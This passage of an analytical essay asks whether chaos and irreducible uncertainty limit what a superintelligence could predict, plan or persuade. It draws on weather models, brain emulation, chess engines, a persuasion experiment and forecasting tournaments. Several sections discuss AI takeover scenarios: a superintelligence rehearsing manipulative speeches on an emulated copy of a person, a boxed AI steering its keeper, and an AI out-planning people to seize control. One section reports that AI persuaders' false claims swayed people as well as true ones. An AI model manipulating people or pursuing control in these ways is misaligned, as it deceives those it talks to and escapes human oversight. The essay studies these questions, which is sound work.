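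*L* × 2*d*/*R* = (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five. If we start with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one path leads to the centre of a disc, the other misses it. A real pinball table also has a slope and bumpers that kick the ball, which make prediction even harder.

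Better measurement helps very little. Someone who measured the ball's position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces, because multiplying by five four times already gives 625. In general, the number of bounces we can predict is roughly

ln(largest error we can tolerate / initial error) / ln 5.

If you can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, you can predict about three bounces. A mind that could place it to within the width of an atom would be a million times more precise, but could predict only about four times as many bounces. Physicists describe such systems by their *Lyapunov time*, the time in which a small uncertainty grows by a factor of about 2.7, which for this ball is a little over half a bounce.

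Other chaotic systems follow the same rule. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) considers an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. A million times more precision extends the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. In the paper's example of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, reducing the starting error from the size of an atom to 10⁻³⁵ metres, close to what many physicists regard as the shortest measurable length, makes the forecast only 5.6 times as long.

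AI Impacts says that nobody could place a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. This is too pessimistic, because the principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. By a rough calculation, it would let us predict the path of an 80-gram steel ball for about ten more bounces, though the jiggling of the atoms in the discs would probably spoil the forecast before then. So 12 bounces isn't a fundamental limit, but a limit of 20 would support the argument just as well.

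### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The weather is the best-known chaotic system, and AI Impacts says nobody can predict it more than ten days ahead. Heninger and Johnson add that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Forecasters may not yet have reached the limit of what is possible. In Penn State's *Predictability Limit*, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang says that reliable forecasts reach nine or ten days, but puts the ultimate limit at about two weeks on average. On his figures, a perfect forecaster could predict the weather only four or five days further ahead than forecasters do now.

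*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues extrapolated from their finding that errors in an early simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz then suggested why better measurements might never get us past some fixed date. In pinball, every thousandfold improvement in precision lets us predict four more bounces, so a mind with unlimited precision could predict the ball forever. In the atmosphere, however, errors grow faster on smaller scales. Suppose that removing our errors about large storms would extend the forecast by a week, removing those about thunderclouds would add half a week, removing those about gusts would add a quarter of a week, and so on. These numbers are made up, but they show how endless improvements could fail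 to get us beyond two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit using GraphCast, a Google forecasting model trained on decades of weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they had a computer repeatedly adjust the starting conditions to make GraphCast's forecast match the weather that actually followed. After ten days the errors were 86 per cent smaller on average than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and at least 77 per cent smaller in every case. For a smaller set of dates, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit the next 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and were still better than the ordinary ones on day 33.

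No real forecaster can look at next month's weather first. A chaotic model is also so sensitive to its starting conditions that if you know the outcome you want, you may well find a small adjustment that produces it. The result is still not trivial, because the computer could adjust only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as it had to match. But when Vonich and Hakim tried the adjusted starting conditions in a different model, Pangu-Weather, the errors fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, so many of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting conditions exist that would give good month-long forecasts, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecast?*, a news article for *Science*, that outside experts were also cautious.

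A deeper problem with using such models to test the limit is that they may lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to make long forecasts impossible. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of several weather models. The smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based simulations, but in the machine-learning models they grew slowly, at the same rate however small they were. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four leading machine-learning models. GraphCast probably shares it, and if it does, its success on past data can't show that the real atmosphere lacks this rapid error growth.

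Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small and fast events. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. A model trained on every variable at every moment reproduced the butterfly effect, but it predicted the *slow* variables about seven times worse than a model trained only on those, at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern, with useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it moves forward a day at a time but only 2.0 days when it moves forward an hour at a time. The researchers argue that a model trained on coarse data learns how small events usually affect large ones, without following each small event and inheriting its errors.

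A mind that tried to simulate every gust might do worse than one that knew which gusts it could ignore. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention an old estimate that forecasting from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed that a forecaster would need to find a past day almost identical to the current one. Today's models use a better method, learning from about 40 years of data, and rival the best physics-based simulations. The two-week limit has a much stronger basis, but estimates of it also vary. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes research suggesting that forecasts could eventually reach about 129 days, though probably no further.

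### Markets, brains and manipulation

A chaotic system can still be predictable on some timescales. AI Impacts suggests that the slow churning of rock in the earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years. If so, chaos wouldn't prevent predictions of the mantle's movement over a human lifetime. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

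The evidence is weaker for markets than for the weather. AI Impacts thinks that markets probably involve some chaos, but that a more important obstacle is that traders exploit the patterns they notice in prices, which tends to destroy those patterns. But the first trader to notice a pattern can get rich before it disappears. *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, which argues that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than us at planning, concedes that a machine that could see the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

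AI Impacts is most interested in the brain. Researchers have observed chaotic behaviour in single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons of sense organs, though all can also behave non-chaotically. The Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. The evidence for chaos in the brain as a whole is poor, because the usual recordings are unpredictable but rarely show whether the cause is chaos or noise. AI Impacts still infers that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in whatever respects the brain is chaotic.

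That doesn't follow from the Lyapunov time. In the pinball game the Lyapunov time is about half a bounce, but someone who could place the ball to within the width of an atom could predict about twelve bounces. If the error in a copied brain started at a millionth of what we could tolerate, the copy would stay close enough to the original for about 14 Lyapunov times. Much of what people do is also easy to predict further ahead than that. For example, you can be fairly sure that a friend will turn up for her own wedding next month. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or that their chaos may average out.

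It draws two further conclusions, both conjectural. The first is that *whole brain emulation*, simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves like the original, may be impossible. If the behaviour of single proteins inside neurons makes a difference, a programmer can't simulate only the neurons but has to simulate the proteins too, and perhaps eventually the atoms. AI Impacts points out that biologists have known since 1986 how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* are connected, but by 2023 nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. It admits that a lack of funding is partly to blame.

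Even if chaos does reach down to the atoms, this shows only that nobody could predict exactly what a particular person will do, and an emulation doesn't have to predict that. If one molecule in your brain had been somewhere else this morning, you might have had different thoughts by lunchtime, but they would still have been the thoughts of someone like you. AI Impacts also suggests that brains may need chaos for some of their abilities, since evolution would otherwise have removed it. But many harmless features survive evolution. And if a brain needs chaos only to make it less predictable, a computer could use random numbers instead.

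The second conjecture is that people may be harder to manipulate than we fear. A superintelligence that could emulate you could test a thousand speeches on the copy and give you the one that worked. Without an emulation, it can't do this, and AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low. It suggests looking at how well people can brainwash one another, but says it hasn't done so. But con artists manipulate people without simulating their neurons. They know what usually works, and they watch the victim's face and change the story if it isn't working. We can learn more about this ceiling from experiments on persuasion than from chaos theory.

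### The claim that no computer could match a brain

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further. They argue that no computer will ever have general intelligence equal to a person's, or even a crow's. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They think narrow AI is very useful, and they accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. In simplified form, their argument is:

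1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system in software, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Such a model is impossible for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible.

They conclude that an intelligence explosion is also impossible, because it would need such a machine. They use "complex system" to mean more than a chaotic one. Its behaviour depends on its history as well as its latest state, and averaging over it loses essential information. They think the obstacle is mathematical, so faster computers won't remove it. They compare building such a machine to making a perpetual motion machine, and say that getting round the problem would take a greater discovery than calculus.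 They are certainly right that nobody has a predictive model of the brain, and they point out that the standard neuroscience textbook has almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems well enough. They put the problem in the same class as telling whether any given program will eventually stop, which has been proved impossible for any program to do in every case. They offer no such proof for complex systems, but they report that the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman thought modelling them well enough would never be possible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

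He also doubts that we need a perfect model. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't have to be mathematically certain of avoiding them. People get by with very incomplete models of a complicated world, and would be overwhelmed if they tried to take everything into account. An AI as intelligent as a person would need abilities within the human range, but it wouldn't have to copy how anybody's brain works.

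This second reply is stronger because it undermines the first two steps of the argument. AlphaZero plays better chess than any grandmaster without emulating one. Landgrebe and Smith would say that this works only in games with fixed rules, and that conversation is different. They thought it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarked in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. The engineers who trained ChatGPT had no mathematical model that could predict what it or the people talking to it would say.

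The argument would also show very little about the best possible mind, even if it were sound. Evolution produced the human brain without a mathematical model, so a better brain could exist even if no engineer could design one.

### Averages and casinos

A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can predict roughly how much it will earn over many bets. On a wheel with one zero, it keeps on average about 2.7 per cent of every bet. If customers place a million one-dollar bets on red or black, the casino can expect to make about $27,000, and the actual amount will very rarely differ from that by more than $3,000. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable in the same way, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than we do.

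They also describe two cases in which this doesn't work. The averages may themselves change unpredictably, as if somebody kept secretly replacing the wheel. Or the system may be able to settle into several different patterns, depending on how it starts. Even then, the system may have stable features, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls. These features are hard to find, so a better mind might find some that we have missed, but it could not recover the details that the chaos has wiped out.

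Gamblers can sometimes do better than the average odds by waiting to bet. In the late 1970s, a group of young physicists hid computers in their shoes and used their toes to time the roulette ball and wheel after the croupier had set them moving. With only a few seconds of rolling left to predict, they could roughly guess where the ball would land, which nobody could have done the day before. A mind that can delay its decision until the outcome is near may never need a long forecast.

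### Control without prediction

Expert pinball players can get high scores by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. According to AI Impacts, they catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This contradicts AI Impacts' own claim that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that lets you perform consistently well. AI Impacts calls this style of play rather boring, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

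You can also control something you can't predict. If you balance a broom upright on your palm, you can't tell which way it would fall if you held your hand still, but you can keep it up by moving your hand. In Heninger's pinball game, suppose a magnet under the board, which is against the rules but physically possible, could push the ball back to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bounce, and the magnet would then correct it again. A fairly clumsy controller could keep the ball between the discs all day this way, while a perfect forecaster who wasn't allowed to touch it would lose track after 12 bounces, or perhaps 20.

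Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA had a spacecraft, ISEE-3, near the earth with a little fuel left. Engineers used small burns and several passes by the moon to send it through the tail of a comet in 1985. Small burns were enough because the motion of a spacecraft between the earth and the moon is chaotic. The engineers could choose the right burns because they could track the spacecraft and correct its course.

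Control also has limits, because the controller has to keep watching the system and act before the errors grow too large. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day to keep control of it. Other people may also be making corrections in the opposite direction. A single nudge with no follow-up is not control, so chaos rules out the story of the boxed AI and its keeper's tone of voice, but not a plan that the AI can check at each step and change if things aren't going as it hoped.

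AI Impacts concedes that engineers can often remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, and that planners of every kind prefer a less chaotic world. It also doubts a claim by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence at long-term planning.

### An argument that proves too much

In its stronger versions, the argument from chaos is that much of the world is chaotic, that nobody can predict chaotic systems for long, and that planning depends on prediction, so a superintelligence could not plan much better than we do. But the same premises apply to people. If they implied that a superintelligence could achieve little by planning, they would imply the same about us, yet people have eradicated smallpox, landed on the moon, and built roofs against weather they could not forecast a month ahead.

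To get round this, a defender has to say that the world contains regularity as well as chaos, and that people have already found nearly all the regularity worth finding. A superintelligence would then be left with only the chaos. This might be true of some subjects, such as pinball, where we know the laws of motion and can calculate how little we would gain from better measurements.

But it is hard to believe about the world in general. A defender would have to explain why useful discoveries should run out about now, after people have been making them for centuries. Chaos theory doesn't explain this, because it describes how quickly errors grow in systems we already understand, not how many patterns we have overlooked in the rest. People had overlooked some even in the weather, the theory's most famous example. Meteorologists had decades of records on their computers before anyone trained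 a model like GraphCast on them.

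## How close are people to the best possible performance?

In chess, people are nowhere near it. The rating formula counts a win as one point and a draw as half, and gives a player who leads by *D* rating points an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* reports that the highest chess rating any person has reached is Carlsen's 2,882, while the best engines are rated above 3,600. A lead of 718 points gives an engine an expected score of 98.4 per cent, up from the 94 per cent that Gwern estimated for Komodo in 2016. Over a hundred games, Carlsen could expect about a point and a half, equivalent to three draws and 97 defeats. This estimate is rough because people earn their ratings by playing people, while engines mostly earn theirs by playing other engines.

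People are even further from perfect play if chess engines also fall short of it. Perfect play is known only for the end of the game, where computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence, far more than any person could plan.

In Go, the machines' lead grew even faster. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 100 games to none (Mind Matters, 2021). A player with a 97 per cent chance of winning each game would win a hundred in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably more than 600 rating points. AlphaGo was therefore still far below the best possible performance when it overtook the best human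 players.

Later Go engines also fell short of perfect play. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an engine stronger than any professional, and it found an unusual way to encircle KataGo's stones. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned this method and won 14 out of 15 games.

Games may be a poor guide to everything else, though. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters, calls them "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Barak and Edelman add in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that a program learning chess can try a move, see what happens and return to the same position to try another. A general can't repeat a battle to compare plans.

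### The first species to manage it

Bostrom's idea that our species started a technological civilisation as soon as it was barely clever enough gives a more general reason to expect headroom. But modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. If the earliest of them were already clever enough, something else held them back, perhaps an unstable climate or a small population, and we may have been some way above the minimum when civilisation began. That still wouldn't mean we were near the maximum. The brain also had to meet requirements that are unrelated to the limits of intelligence and that a warehouse-sized computer doesn't face. It uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.

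Bostrom's argument makes it unlikely that people are near the ceiling at everything, but it doesn't show how much better than people a machine could be at any particular task. It also concerns brains, and people rarely rely on their brains alone. Barak and Edelman credit the scientific revolution with multiplying economic output about 10,000 times, as far as such comparisons mean anything, and point out that people did this with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. If they are right, a machine would have to outdo billions of people with libraries, laboratories and machines of their own to take over the world.

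### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman use this comparison to argue that there is little room above human performance where it matters most. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but doubt that it could seize control of the world by planning further ahead than we can. They distinguish between work that people can judge once it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design, and strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until years later. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. In their view, an AI engineer might easily outclass an unaided human one, but the AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over the human one.

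Their reason is that uncertainty grows as we look further ahead. Sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones by a wide margin at first, but eventually neither does better than a rule of thumb, which requires only limited skill. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", neither too easy to reward effort nor too hard.

Barak and Edelman reproduce average scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests for men who later went into various occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet these company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman say, we would expect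 leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the average.

In the same figures, however, the heads of larger companies, which presumably have longer and more complicated plans, were more intelligent on average. Those running companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above the average, while those with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above it. Doctors may score highest partly because medical schools select students by their grades, while voters and company boards don't choose leaders that way. Since all the scores come from people, we can't learn much from them about a mind far outside the human range.

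Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, partly agrees with Barak and Edelman but disputes their explanation. They claim that reaching the best possible performance takes less skill when the goal is distant. He replies that this need not be so, because working out good rules of thumb, and when to use them, is itself difficult. He argues instead that the *marginal benefit* of intelligence falls, so that each extra bit of it improves performance less. Suppose that one more standard deviation of intelligence would make an engineer 10 per cent better but a chief executive only 1 per cent better. A company that had to choose between intelligence and charm might then hire the more intelligent engineer and the more charming chief executive. This would explain the Swedish data even if the ideal chief executive were far more intelligent than anyone alive.

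He doubts their conclusion about people with narrow AI tools because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The argument about long horizons suggests that the gap is smaller than we might expect, but not that it is close to zero. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay adds that an AI would need to find only one long-term plan that gave it a big advantage, so they would have to show that no such plan exists.

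Chess is a discouraging precedent for teams of humans and machines. Barak and Edelman write that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with an engine could consistently beat an engine alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would be unnecessary.

### Two predictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people's limitations rarely matter as much in real life as they do in chess. They think much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible and that people are already near the limit. They make the testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same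 prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. Whether that is right depends on how literally we read the predictions.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about superhuman persuasion. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. But a dog can't understand an explanation, so the comparison may understate how well a clever speaker can persuade adults.

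*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

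To make the human side strong, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with the control group, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the tournament winners by 7.2, the canvassers by 6.9 and a sample of ordinary people by 4.7. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders, and none exceeded the AI average.

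Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

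The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the persuaders, human and machine, the number of claims was closely related to how many minds they changed, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. So these systems seem to have won by making more claims, not through deeper insight into people. Deutsch would call this an advantage in speed. It still shows that people fall short of the best possible performance, because no amount of coaching would let human debaters type 300 words in a second. The tie at human speed also doesn't rule out a better mind choosing its 50 words more cleverly.

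These three experiments don't directly test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own self-interest. The fourth comes closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

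Giving a few pence to a children's charity is against your interest only in the narrowest sense, and many people are glad to do it. A proper test would measure whether an AI was better than a con artist at getting people to hand over their savings, and no ethics committee would approve that. The canvassers also worked alone, without the automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. So their prediction may still be true as worded. But they based it on the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, which is wrong for text conversations with strangers.

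The limit on persuasion may be fairly low, as AI Impacts guessed. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Whether the limit is low depends partly on whether the effects of many conversations with the same person would add up, which nobody has tested, and on how well machines do in speech or against a friend the person already trusts.

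### Forecasters and bots

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that people were still ahead of AI at forecasting and projected that AI would overtake its best forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had answered questions such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

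Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that machines are as good as people. The forecaster does think machines are now close, and his explanation is again speed. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

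A tougher comparison is with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times, research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. An estimate of the ceiling based on regular forecasters would therefore have been much too low. The finding doesn't show whether superforecasters had reached the ceiling.

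In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its test. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

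Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them, and teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a motive to say this, but the objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams. *Not So Fast* also objects that an AI can do well by copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the prices they were given, so a program that simply repeated those prices would have been hard to beat.

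The Financial Times tested an AI on past American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI forecast them about as well as the market did, while superforecasters did better. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting claims of parity based on such tests, because information about the outcome can leak to the AI. But a leak would have helped the AI, so it can't explain why the AI failed to beat the market.

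The fairest test of the prediction compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −20.0 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero is a tie. The Pros' latest lead is so small that it could easily be luck. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

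A small difference in scores is hard to interpret, because chance plays such a large part in them. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average score will be

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part of the error is irreducible. When the true chance is 70 per cent, even a perfect forecaster will have an average squared error of 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. You would need more than 300 such questions to have a 50 per cent chance of telling the two forecasters apart by the usual statistical standard. Since nobody knows the true chance of an election result, we can't work out how much of the best forecasters' error is irreducible.

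Betting profits are another clue, because someone who reliably makes money must know something the market price leaves out. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made 6 per cent between June and September on a portfolio that began at $100,000, by letting its AI look for pricing mistakes. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is nearly sixteen doublings. Someone guessing at even odds would win sixteen bets in a row about once in 65,536 attempts, so on a popular exchange a few customers will do this by luck.

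For now, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting stands, because machines have caught up with teams of trained people but have not clearly passed them. The bots might be about to overtake the Pros, or both might be approaching the same ceiling, and we can't tell which from the way the gap closed.

The tournaments also leave out conditional questions, which are about what would happen *if* someone took a particular action. Planners need to answer these to decide what to do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. So Barak and Edelman's human chief executive may keep an advantage for a while, though this would be due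 to the weakness of current AI systems rather than a low ceiling on the task.

### How a child's life will turn out

The strongest evidence of a low ceiling comes from attempts to predict individual lives. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers had recorded 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, from the birth of a child until the child was nine. The challenge was to use this information to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers knew the answers but kept many of them secret, and 160 teams submitted predictions.

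They scored each team by

*R*² = 1 − (the team's total squared error) / (the total squared error from guessing the average every time).

A perfect set of predictions would score 1, and guessing the average for everyone would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay the bills, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables, most of them facts about the mother when the child was born, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. If a cleverer method could have predicted the outcomes much better from these data, we would expect at least one of the 160 teams to have clearly outperformed the others.

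The small number of families may have limited the teams. They could learn from only about half of the families, or about two thousand, so they had roughly six variables for every family. With that ratio, any method will have trouble telling a subtle pattern from a coincidence. Data on a million families might have revealed more patterns.

Ian Lundberg, Salganik and their colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to try to find out what had gone wrong. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), they distinguish between errors that arise because a method has learned too little from its data and errors that no method could avoid with the same information. They call the second kind irreducible, but it includes errors caused by information that the survey failed to collect or measured badly. A superior mind could ask better questions and discover, for example,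 that a neighbour helps a girl with her homework every evening, but nobody can tell from her records at age nine that her father will have a car accident when she is twelve.

Better records do help with some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a system called life2vec on official records of the Danish population, including jobs, income and visits to the doctor. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within the following four years. It correctly predicted whether a person had died in roughly 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Death is very different from school grades, so we can't infer from this result how much richer data would have helped in the Fragile Families Challenge.

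Some of the uncertainty in the challenge was clearly about events that had not happened yet, since a child's grades at fourteen would almost certainly predict the grades at fifteen much better than anything recorded at nine. But nobody knows how much of the rest would have remained even with all the data researchers could obtain, and it's difficult to see how anyone could find out. If more data improved the predictions, the limit was higher than researchers had thought, but if it didn't, they might have reached the limit or they might have recorded the wrong things.

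## How much more could a better pattern finder learn from the same evidence?

The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge used the same records, and none made much better predictions from them than a simple formula did. Other evidence may hold patterns that people have missed. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that a machine could surpass us largely by finding and using such patterns better than we do. In a revised version, Sotala asks how much better than people AI could become at "using small amounts of sense data to learn to predict" which actions will best achieve its goals.

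A learner has high *sample efficiency* if it needs little data to reach a given level of skill. Sotala thinks a mind with far higher sample efficiency than ours would probably count as a quality superintelligence. If he is right, a quality superintelligence wouldn't need any ideas that humans can't understand, and Deutsch could accept that such a mind is possible.

### How experts do it

Sotala bases his argument on research into human experts, much of it by the psychologist Gary Klein. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house with a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, with little effect. The room was also too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for such a hot one. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. At first he attributed his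 decision to extra-sensory perception, but Sotala attributes it to pattern recognition, because the fire didn't match what experience had taught the lieutenant about kitchen fires.

When experts don't recognise a situation, they imagine step by step how it might have arisen and what would happen if they acted. Klein found that these mental simulations usually contain only about three causes and six steps. One economist used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would develop after communism. Less expert people could name only two of the three causes and had no simulation. Unemployment rose more slowly than the economist expected, because the government was slower to close failing factories than it had promised. He could then include the government's caution in his next model.

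Sotala thinks a machine could improve on both skills. With a larger working memory, it could simulate many more causes, state exactly how each affects the others, and correct the model after every mistake. It could also follow several lines of research at once and combine the results. The superforecaster Bill Flack took them one at a time when he had to predict whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then considered whether Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, and whether someone might have planted the polonium after his death. As for pattern recognition, Sotala cites a 2013 study of Facebook users that found a link no human expert would have thought to look for. Men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were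 more likely to be heterosexual.

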